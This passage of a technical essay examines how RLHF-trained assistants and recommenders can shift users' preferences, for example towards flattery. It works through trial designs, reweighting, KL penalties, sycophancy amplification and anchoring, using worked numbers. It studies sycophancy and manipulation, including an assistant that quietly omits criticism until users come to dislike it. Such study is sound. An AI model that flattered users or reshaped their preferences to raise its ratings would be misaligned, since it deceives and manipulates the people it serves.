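$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times0.32}{1000}+\frac{0.56\times0.44}{1000}}\approx 0.0215$$

or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 16 points. The January answers don't enter this calculation, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. The developer needs them only to estimate the drift and to check that the groups did start out alike.

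Both groups judge the same pair, so the 12-point difference can't come from changed options. It could come from changed reports or changed preferences. Giving the relevant facts to a random half of each group would help separate the two, as in the business-plan example.

The estimate also assumes that the new assistant affects only the people who use it. But users may talk to people in the baseline group, or send them flattering messages that the assistant helped to write. If this contact shifted the baseline group's preferences a quarter as much as using the assistant does, the 12-point difference between the groups would be only three quarters of the true shift, which would be 12/0.75 = 16 points. Of the baseline group's 6-point change, 4 points would then come from the new assistant and only 2 from drift.

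Comparing the two groups doesn't show how much of the effect spread between them. One remedy is to assign each workplace to a single version, so that most people who talk to each other use the same one. But colleagues tend to answer alike, so each extra person from a workplace adds less information. If each group had 20 workplaces of 50 people, and differences between workplaces accounted for 5% of the variation in answers, the interval would widen to about 4 to 20 points.

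Users who dislike the assistant may stop using it and skip the April survey. Suppose 150 of its 1,000 users did so, and only a third of them would have chosen the flattering answer. The survey's 68% then covers only the 850 who stayed. Including all 1,000 lowers that figure to about 63% and the induced shift from 12 points to 7. The developer should try to survey people who quit.

Even a trial without these problems compares only two policies over three months. If the baseline is an older version of the assistant, any influence that both versions share counts as drift. A group with no assistant would avoid this, but few people would agree to give up every chatbot for three months. The 12 points are also an average, so the assistant may have won over 12% of its users and put off none, or won over 30% and put off 18%.

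### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer that updates its policy every week can't run a three-month trial for each version. But the developer can reuse comparisons that people have already made if training has changed only the options they compare. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this idea to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes.

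Collecting more pairs of answers from the starting policy, π₁, may not keep the reward model's scores reliable once training has changed the policy. If the reward model is too simple to match people's judgments everywhere, it will fit best where it has the most data, so even unlimited data from π₁ would tune it to π₁'s answers.

Ackermann and colleagues instead count each old comparison in proportion to how likely the current policy π would be to produce it. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the weight is

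$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the flattering answer, and half as likely to write the plain one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The full ratio also contains the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l under each policy. The method cancels these two probabilities, which is correct only if people would judge the pair the same way whichever policy they had been using. It therefore corrects for changes in which answers people compare, but not for changes in their preferences or in how they report them.

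The weights change with every update to the policy, and refitting the reward model each time would take too much compute. The team therefore trains the policy for a long stretch, refits the reward model with new weights, and repeats this once or twice. At each stage, it also changes the penalty for straying so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one. This requires no new answers or judgments.

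In the experiments, a larger reward model supplied the judgments in place of people. On a summarisation task, a small language model trained in the standard way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, averaged over three runs. With the new method and three stages of training, it beat them 73.6% of the time. On a chatbot task, the win rate rose less, from 21.3% to 24.5%. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the judgments for the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

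It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the reweighting. The probability of a whole answer is a product over all its tokens, so raw weights can be enormous or tiny, and a few comparisons could dominate the fit. To prevent this, the team flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

A test that removed parts of the method supports this doubt. In single runs on the summaries, standard training had a win rate of 59.6% and the two-stage method 68.6%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the penalty's reference point gave 67.5%. That change accounts for about eight of the nine points gained, and the remaining point is within the variation the team saw between runs. A third stage raised the win rate to 71.7%, so reweighting may matter more over several rounds.

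The stand-in judges had fixed preferences, so these experiments couldn't test what happens when preferences change. If users have come to want praise, reweighting January's comparisons would still reproduce January's judgments, so it could help check whether preferences have changed. Suppose the reweighted reward model predicts that 58% of people will choose the new flattering answer, but 68% do. If the model is accurate for the new answers, better options explain 8 of the 18 points above 50%, and something else explains the other 10.

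*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead uses a few comparisons and people's response times to adapt to new preferences, whatever caused the change.

### Assuming how people respond

A developer has data only about policies it has already deployed. To predict the effect of another one, it has to assume something about the form of people's response. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, assume that the response is linear:

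$$z_\theta=z_0+\mu\theta$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, z₀ is the data that would appear if all the parameters were zero, and μ describes how far each parameter moves the data. Their method has two stages:

1. Deploy randomly chosen models and estimate μ from the data that follow each one. Then deploy the model with all its parameters at zero to collect samples of z₀.
2. Predict the data for any other model by adding μθ to those samples, and choose the model with the lowest loss on its own predicted data.

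They developed it because retraining can settle on the worst model available. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, deploying a model θ moves the data to z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches 0, where the loss is 0. Any other θ has a lower loss, −0.25θ², on the data it produces.

Let θ be the assistant's level of praise. Suppose users who get level 0 come to want level 3 on average, those who get level 2 come to want 4.2, and those who get level 6 come to want 6.6. Each point of praise adds 0.6 to the level people want. If the loss is the squared gap between what people want and what they get, the best level is 7.5, because 3 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 7.5. The method would therefore give level 7.5 to people who would have wanted 3 if the assistant had never praised them. A developer could instead use the same estimate to work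 out what each user would have wanted without praise, by subtracting 0.6 times the level of praise she has received from the level she now asks for.

Even then, 3 is what people want after using an assistant that never praises, which may differ from what they would want without an assistant, because using that one may also affect their tastes. In Miller and colleagues' model, zero is the point of no influence, but a language model with all its parameters at zero couldn't write a sentence, so the developer of an assistant would have to choose a different, meaningful baseline.

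The linear assumption greatly reduces the number of samples needed. With d parameters, the number needed to get within Δ of the lowest possible loss grows roughly as d/Δ for this method, compared with d²/Δ² for general search methods. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a thousand samples compared with a million, ignoring constants. In a simulation of credit scoring with weak influence, the method needed a few thousand samples, while a search method hadn't fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants responded in exactly the linear way that the method assumes.

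Other methods need different assumptions. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the shift as the developer deploys successive models and uses the estimates to choose each update. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, assume the developer knows the form of the shift but not the distribution of the data. Their guarantee holds even when the shift is strong, provided that a more accurate model makes classification harder, as when loan applicants alter their applications to get past the model. Users who come to like whatever an assistant offers make its task easier, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

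A linear response to the current model also leaves out the history of what a person has seen. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model that history directly. They represent a person's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, p and q. Her liking for the item is the inner product pᵀq, which runs from −1 to 1. Each time she sees an item, her preferences move towards it if she likes it and away from it if she doesn't:

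$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q_t)\,q_t$$

The model then rescales the result to length 1. The step size η determines how strongly one exposure affects her. With η = 0.1, repeated exposure to a flattering style would change two people's liking for it as follows:

| Exposures | Person who slightly likes it | Person who slightly dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
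| 20 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 30 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

Dean and Morgenstern show that a system can very easily get high ratings under this model, just by finding something a person mildly likes and repeatedly recommending it. They therefore also study how to recommend things people like without changing their preferences much. Given a person's initial preferences and a varied enough collection of items, the system can choose a mix whose effects on those preferences roughly cancel out.

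They also give conditions under which a system can infer a person's initial preferences from her reactions, even though every recommendation changes them. The system can work backwards from the items it showed her and the rule by which her preferences change, but it needs the right rule. For example, a user whose liking for flattery is 0.47 after ten exposures started at 0.20 if η is 0.1, but at 0.31 if η is 0.05.

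Even the direction of a system's effect on preferences depends on the psychological mechanism. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models three known effects and finds in simulations that they behave differently. Mere exposure makes people like what they see often, operant conditioning makes them repeat what has rewarded them, and hedonic adaptation makes pleasures fade as people get used to them. After three months of praise, mere exposure would leave users fonder of it, while hedonic adaptation would leave them harder to please. Researchers can also learn a model of preference change from a recommender's logs, but if the logs come from a single policy, the identification problem remains.

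### Searching by trial, with people in each trial

A developer who doesn't trust any assumed form can try small changes to the policy and see which ones work better once people have responded. Chen and Huang's algorithm does this. It picks a random direction u, deploys one policy slightly to each side of the current one, and compares the rewards they earn. Averaging over N directions gives an estimate of how to improve the policy:

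$$\hat g=\frac{m}{2\delta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V(\pi+\delta u_i)-V(\pi-\delta u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

V(π) is the reward that π earns in the environment it produces, δ is the size of the change, and m is the number of ways the policy can vary independently. In a problem with five states and four actions, m is 15, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

The guarantee requires that people's response vary smoothly with the policy and that the bonus for unpredictable choices be strong enough relative to that response. V includes the effects of any change in the options, the reports or the preferences. The search therefore covers every kind of dependence at once, but the developer can't tell from a rise in V which of them changed.

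Trials on people would take a very long time and a very large number of participants. The number of policy evaluations the algorithm needs to get within ε of the best reward grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ε = 0.1 means 100 rounds of 200 policies each. If people take three months to respond, the search takes 25 years, even if the developer tests all 200 policies in a round at the same time. With 1,000 people for each policy, every round needs 200,000 people. Chen and Huang tested the algorithm only in simulation, where a trial takes only computing time.

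A thousand people might not be enough, either. With that many, the two-group trial measured the difference to within about 4 points, but small changes to a policy may have much smaller effects. Measuring a difference to within 1 point would take about 18,000 people per group. The developer also couldn't simply reuse participants, because someone who acquired a taste for praise in one trial would bring it to the next.

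Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, suggest thinking of such a pair of trials as dividing the population in half and giving each half a different model, and point out that one individual can't receive both. When feedback arrives from one person at a time, the algorithm must learn from single trials, which give noisier estimates. The bound on its total excess loss over T rounds is therefore weaker, growing as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

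### Separating outside change from the system's own effect

Searches that take years also have to cope with changes the system didn't cause. Lee and Zrnic's main contribution is a model that includes both. In round t, the data come from a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes for other reasons, such as seasons or new laws, and α_t is P_t's share.

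A larger outside share makes retraining more stable because less of the data responds to the model. Without outside data, retraining is guaranteed to converge if εβ/γ, a quantity from Perdomo and colleagues' theory, is below 1. With an outside share of α_t, this quantity is multiplied by 1 − α_t. For example, the original guarantee doesn't apply if εβ/γ is 1.2. But an outside share of 30% reduces it to 0.84, so retraining moves towards the model that is stable in that round.

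The disadvantage is that the stable model may itself keep changing. Lee and Zrnic tested this with 30,000 people's credit records and simulated applicants who changed their details to improve their scores. A larger outside share made retraining do worse relative to the stable models when the outside part changed at random in every round, but better when it stayed fixed.

Lee and Zrnic take the split between the outside and responsive parts as given, but ordinary feedback doesn't reveal it. Suppose 68% of all users choose the flattering answer, and 56% of the outside part do. If the outside part makes up half of users, 80% of the responsive part must choose flattery, because the average of 80 and 56 is 68. If it makes up a quarter, the figure for the responsive part is 72%, but the developer still sees 68% overall.

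The mixture also divides the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't, but drift and influence can both act on the same person. A developer still needs a comparison group in every round to separate the two in practice. Keeping one group on the baseline policy for years would show the drift in each period, but over time more of the system's influence might reach that group, and the people willing to stay on an old version might become less typical.

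### Learning and manipulation can produce the same shift

Even a perfect two-group trial would show only how much the new assistant changed users' preferences, not how it changed them. Suppose the assistant raised the preference for flattering answers by 12 points. Users may have found that encouragement kept them working on their business plans, and come to value it for that reason. Or the assistant may have gradually left out criticism until users found any criticism unpleasant. It could have done this without saying anything false, so giving users the missing facts might not change their answers. Many people would call the first change learning and the second manipulation, but the estimate would be 12 points in both cases.

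Dean and Morgenstern avoid this judgment by treating non-manipulation as keeping preferences where they started. Their alternative objective rewards the system at each step for the similarity between the person's current and initial preferences, $p_t^{\top}p_0$. This objective would give a low score to a good teacher whose pupils come to enjoy harder books, because their tastes have changed.

An assistant can also influence preferences by keeping them from changing. In the trial, the baseline group moved from 50% to 56% without the new assistant. An assistant that held its users at 50% would have an induced shift of −6 points, because it would have prevented that change. If the change came from experience with real investors, the assistant would have kept its users from learning. The developer would have to find out what changed the baseline group's minds and how the assistant prevented the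 same change, and then decide whether that was an acceptable way to influence someone.

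## Anchoring to a reference policy or to reference data

A developer that can't measure how far a system has shifted people's preferences can still try to limit how far training follows those shifts. To do this, it needs an *anchor*, a fixed reference that training has to stay close to. Developers already penalise a policy for departing from an earlier policy, and they mix data that the system didn't produce into its training set. The earlier policy or the outside data could serve as an anchor, though developers mostly use them for other reasons.

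### The penalty for departing from a reference policy

The penalty in RLHF compares the policy π with a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model as it was before RLHF began. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities over the answers that π writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

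The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. If the reference policy writes the flattering answer and the plain one equally often, a policy that flatters 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.08, and one that flatters 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.64.

Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof of which policy is best. Define

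$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives ln π_ref = ln π* − r/β + ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reward and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the best policy is π*. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

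The formula contains two policies and a reward, but no earlier record of what people wanted. If their preferences change, the developer refits the reward model and the policy follows. With a reference policy that flatters half the time, the best policy flatters this often:

| People who choose the flattering answer | Reward gap | Best policy with β = 1 | Best policy with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
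| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 99% |

The penalty can limit the system's influence indirectly, because users see less flattery than they would without it. But the reference policy already flatters half the time. If that is enough to move users from 50% to 70%, a policy trained with β = 0.5 will flatter 84% of the time. This may move users further, increasing the reward for flattery while the penalty stays the same.

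*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards that are wrong from the start. It calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't repair the reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the penalty.

### Moving the reference

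Other developers keep the penalty but replace the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that the penalty can come to dominate training, at which point the policy almost stops changing. It therefore periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues' method for reusing old comparisons does much the same between its stages.

Resetting the reference policy during training has advantages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which training with a fixed reference drives the probability of the best answer almost to zero, even as the average reward keeps rising. Training then takes an extremely long time to recover. With resets, the developer can use a strong penalty to keep each step small and still reach the policy with the highest reward. *Gradient Regularization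 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets led training to policies on which the reward model was more accurate.

But if small steps can reach the highest reward from anywhere, the penalty no longer limits the total distance. With the same reward in every round, n rounds with resets give

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

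so ten rounds with β = 5 lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.5. If 70% of people choose the flattering answer, the policy goes from flattering 50% of the time to 54% after one round and 84% after ten. A developer who wants an anchor has to keep the original reference. Even that doesn't prevent the alignment collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which retraining reinforces the reward model's errors. The term they say standard training omits is the same for a fixed reference as for last round's policy.

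### How flattery increases despite the penalty

A fixed reference can also fail when nobody's preferences change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The formula for the best policy implies that training changes the rate of agreement by

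$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive if, among answers sampled from the reference policy, the agreeing ones have a higher average e^(r/β) than the corrective ones. Agreement increases for any finite β that keeps the covariance positive, though the penalty affects the size of the increase.

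When the penalty is strong, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is weak, the few answers with the highest rewards matter most, and training can increase agreement even if agreeing answers have the lower average. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. All the corrective answers have a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, and with a strong penalty (β = 5) training reduces their share from 50% to 47%. With β = 1 their share rises to 52%, and with β = 0.5 to 85%. A developer who tested the reward model only under a strong penalty would wrongly conclude that it discourages agreement in general.

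Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a corrective one. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, agreement has the higher average reward when the average log-odds of choosing it are positive. This average can be negative even when most people choose agreement in most pairs. For example, if 60% choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% do in the last, the average is −0.09. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users rating their own conversations do, because they may share the mistake being corrected.

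To see how common such gaps are, the team took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to a first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the team sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change. But the model was told whether to agree or correct in the 128 answers, so they may differ from what it would write without that instruction, and choosing the best of several samples is not the same as training with a KL penalty.

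They also propose a correction: subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever the user's belief is false. With m₁ and m₀ as the averages of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and corrective answers,

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with β = 0.5, m₁ is 41.2 and m₀ is 7.4, so λ is 0.86, and the correction brings the share of agreeing answers back from 85% to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the corrected one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They haven't trained a model with this correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers.

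The correction anchors only one behaviour, not the whole policy, and it still applies if users come to like agreement more, provided the developer recalculates λ. But the reference policy sets the standard, so a model that endorsed half of its users' errors before training may still do so afterwards. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes. Someone must also know that the user's belief is false, so the correction can help with changed reports, but not with a user who knows the facts and has come to want praise.

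### Training on what users select

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study anchoring to data instead of a policy, and let users' preferences change in response to the system. In their model, a system produces outputs of n types, such as pictures of different animals, and p_t(x) is the share of type x in round t. Each type has a unit-length feature vector φ(x). The vector w_t describes what users like in round t, and their reward for type x is the inner product r = w_tᵀφ(x).

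Users see K outputs and pick one. The chance that they pick an output is proportional to e^(τr), so a larger τ makes them choosier. With two outputs this is the Bradley-Terry model. The developer trains the next model on a mixture in which users selected a share s and the remaining 1 − s comes from a fixed *reference dataset*, such as real photographs. This gives the model update

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+s\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

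where p_ref(x) is the share of type x in the reference data and H_t(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of that type. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, H_t(x) is e^(τr) divided by its average over the current outputs. Without reference data, each round then produces the same result as KL-penalised training with β = 1/τ and a reference policy reset to last round's model.

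Preferences move a fraction α of the way towards the average features of the new model's output, φ̄:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,w_t+\alpha\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Suppose there are only two types of output, flattering and plain, with no features in common. The system starts with equal shares, and users like flattery slightly more (0.6 compared with 0.4). With τ = 5, α = 0.1, no reference data and many outputs to choose from, the flattering share goes from 50% to 73%, 89% and 97% in three rounds. It would reach 95% even if users' preferences never moved, because each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to plain outputs. If users' initial preferences had been reversed, plain outputs would have taken over in the same way.

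Wei and colleagues show that, when users select all the training data, each type has its own equilibrium, in which the system produces only that type and users' preferences match it. They also prove that the system moves to such an equilibrium if it starts close enough. For types with no features in common, the proof applies only if the winning type starts with more than 87.5% of the output. The claim that a small early lead is enough therefore rests on calculations like the one above and on simulations.

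They simulated the process with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images, a formula standing in for users selected 5,000 of them, and they trained the generator on 5,000 selected or real images. When the simulated users at first liked only airplanes and the training data included no real photographs, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users at first liked only cats, the generator came to produce mostly cats.

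When 90% of the training data came from an even mix of real photographs, the ten classes kept nearly equal shares whether the users had started with airplanes or cats. Intermediate mixtures gave intermediate results, such as about 50% airplanes with half real data. Without real data, a second image generator shifted more slowly, reaching about 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reached over 90% sports stories in ten rounds when its simulated readers preferred sports.

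### What the theorem and the simulation establish

Wei and colleagues explain the near-equal shares with a theorem. If

$$s\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

then the system has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. L_p and L_w are upper limits on how strongly a round of selection responds to changes in the output and in preferences. The experiments used τ = 5, for which L_p is about 9.7 × 10⁸ and L_w about 4.9 × 10⁹. The condition then requires s to be below 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹, or less than one selected image in ten billion. The runs used one in ten, about a billion times too many, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

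The data mixture is enough to explain the near-equal shares. If 90% of the data is real photographs spread evenly over ten classes, each class gets at least 9% of the output. No class can exceed 19%, even if users' choices give it all of the remaining 10%. The shares would therefore have been nearly equal even if users' preferences had been fixed.

The theorem's condition is far stricter than necessary, but some condition is needed. With ten classes that have no features in common, τ = 5, selection from many images, and half of the data real, the equations have at least eleven stable equilibria: one with equal shares, and ten in which a single class makes up about 50% of the output and users like that class most. The equilibrium reached depends on where the system and its users started. A developer who replaced half of the user-selected data with an even reference set could therefore still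 get a model whose output is about half airplanes or about half cats.

The simulation also provides little evidence about changing preferences. The team set α to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the users' original preferences still had a weight of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Wei and colleagues report that preferences moved in much the same way for every mixture, and that the mixture caused the differences in output. In the run with 90% real data, the simulated users still mostly wanted airplanes at the end, while the system gave them all ten classes.

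With faster adaptation (α = 0.3) and no real data, seeing all ten classes at first weakened the users' preference for airplanes, so airplanes came to dominate more slowly. That preference recovered as airplanes became more common.

In the long run, preferences in the model follow the anchor, because at any equilibrium w equals the average features of the output, wherever w began. With enough real photographs, users who liked only airplanes would come to like all ten classes about equally, though half of that change would take about 69 rounds at α = 0.01. Reference data can therefore stop the system from pulling people towards one type of output, but it does this by pulling them towards the mix in the dataset, which need not be closer to what they wanted before.

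### Choosing the reference data

Since the reference data shape the outcome, Wei and colleagues ask how to choose the data cheaply. In their example, frogs, horses, ships and trucks must each make up at least 8% of the output. Photographs of these four cost 25 to 30 units each, compared with one unit for a photograph of an airplane or automobile. The simulated users again start out liking only airplanes.

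| Reference data | Share selected by users | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix meets the target at a third less cost than the even mix that also meets it. That comparison is somewhat generous to the designed mix, because the team didn't test an even mix with a user-selected share between 20% and 50%. Linear interpolation between the two results suggests that a share of about 33% would have been enough, at a cost of about 54,600, which would reduce the saving to about a fifth.

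The design works by giving almost all of the reference data to the four protected classes, about 24% to each, and the remaining 3% to automobiles. Reference data makes up a third of the training set, so it supplies each protected class with 8% of the total, which is exactly the target. Birds, cats, deer and dogs get no reference data and depend entirely on users who prefer airplanes. A developer using this method for an assistant would have to list every kind of answer worth protecting, and anything left off the list could disappear.

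The method also assumes that the trained model reproduces the mixture it was trained on. GPT-2 didn't, even when trained on reference data alone. The team raised its internal target to compensate, but world news still made up 14.0% of the output instead of the intended 15%.

### An anchor that ignores good reasons to change

For an assistant, the reference data could be what users said they wanted before they first used it. Consider the user whose preferred level of praise followed the assistant's from 0 to 8. Suppose the developer now gives her original answer of 0 a weight of 0.2 and her latest answer a weight of 0.8:

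$$\text{offer}=0.2\times 0+0.8\times\text{latest answer}$$

As before, her answer is 0.2 times what she wants plus 0.8 times what she is offered, and she comes to want the level she names. She starts out wanting 8, so the assistant offers 6.4 and she answers 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 6.4 = 6.72. The next offer is 5.38 and her next answer is 5.64. The level she wants falls from 8 to 6.72 to 5.64 and tends to 0, so the anchor undoes a change that ordinary retraining would have made permanent.

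The same thing happens if she had a good reason to change. She may have found that encouragement keeps her working on her business plan, and that she gives up without it. In that case the original 0 was a poor guide to what would help her, but the calculation can't account for this. As the assistant withdraws the praise, she gradually stops asking for it. By the end, she gets what she says she wants, so the developer sees no sign of a mistake.

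Giving the anchor less weight doesn't solve the problem, because it only slows her return to the original measurement. If the anchor's weight is a, each round multiplies her preference by 1 − 0.8a. Her preference halves in about four rounds with a weight of 0.2 and in about 86 with a weight of 0.01, but it tends to 0 in both cases. If she had been in an unusual mood when she was first measured and had said 5, her preference would return to 5.

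If a user doesn't adapt and wants 8 whatever she is offered, the offers settle at about 3.6 and her answers at about 4.4. She never gets what she wants, but the gap between her answers and the offers remains visible, which makes the anchor easier to check with her than with the users it influences most.

Periodically replacing the old measurement with a new one can preserve the assistant's influence. If the developer asks her now, she says 8, and anchoring to 8 preserves whatever effect the assistant had on her. Resetting the reference policy has the same weakness, because each update can include a small shift and the shifts add up. To update the anchor to reflect her good reasons and not the assistant's influence, the developer would have to know how much of the move from 0 to 8 she would have made without that influence.

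## Anchoring to the preferences people would have had without the system

The user who came to want a praise level of 8 might want 0, 3 or even 8 today if she had never used the assistant. The level she would want in that case would make a better anchor than her original answer, because it would include changes in her preferences that the assistant didn't cause, and the assistant couldn't influence it. But nobody can observe that level, because she did use the assistant.

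The natural-shift and constrained objectives assume that a developer knows how preferences would have evolved without the system. In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to estimate this from records of behaviour. They worked on recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or articles people see.

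### Predicting how users would have changed

Like Dean and Morgenstern's model, the study represents a user's preferences at step t and each item as arrows, u_t and x, and measures her engagement with the item by their inner product, xᵀu_t. At each step the recommender shows her a mix of items, called a slate, and she picks one. The chance that she picks x depends on its share of the slate, s(x), and on how well it fits her preferences:

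$$P(x\mid s,u_t)\propto s(x)\,e^{\beta x^{\top}u_t}$$

A larger β means that she picks what she likes more consistently.

A real recommender records slates and choices, but never preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network in three steps:

1. The network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates her next preferences, as a probability distribution.
2. The formula above turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate.
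3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users picked.

Simulation can forecast the effect of a new recommender before anyone deploys it. At each step, the recommender chooses a slate, a choice is drawn from the network's prediction, and both are added to the user's history. Averaging many of these simulated futures gives the preferences that the recommender would probably produce.

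Forecasting natural drift also requires a recommender, because the network predicts preferences only from slates and choices. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would ask how people's preferences would change if they could see and weigh all the available content themselves. Since nobody has data on such people, the study substitutes a recommender that picks items at random. If u_t^rnd stands for the preferences that a user would have had under random recommendations, the distance from natural drift is

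$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

where x_t is what she picks under the recommender being tested. The distance is large if she enjoys items that she would not have enjoyed otherwise. A similar distance compares her current preferences with her initial ones, u₀. In training, the team subtracts both distances from engagement. With a weight of one third on each, the result is the average of three scores for the same items:

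$$\frac13\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t+x_t^{\top}u_0+x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

### How the recommenders compared

Checking the network's estimates requires people's true preferences, which no dataset contains, so the researchers simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle. Preferences started at around 130° and drifted towards whatever users expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Consistent users yield more engagement, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving preferences to 270°. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

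The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. On 2,500 others, it predicted users' next preferences about as well as an exact calculation based on the simulation's true model of users. Its predictions stayed accurate when the team gave it a somewhat wrong formula for how users choose, though larger errors made them worse. It also predicted fairly well how preferences would drift under random recommendations. That policy was not in the data, but this was an easy test because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed the same even mix of content 80% of the time.

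The team then trained four recommenders. Two maximised engagement and two maximised the penalised objective. In each pair, one optimised over a long horizon and the other only for the next step. The table gives each recommender's total score under users' current, initial and natural preferences.

| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
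| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
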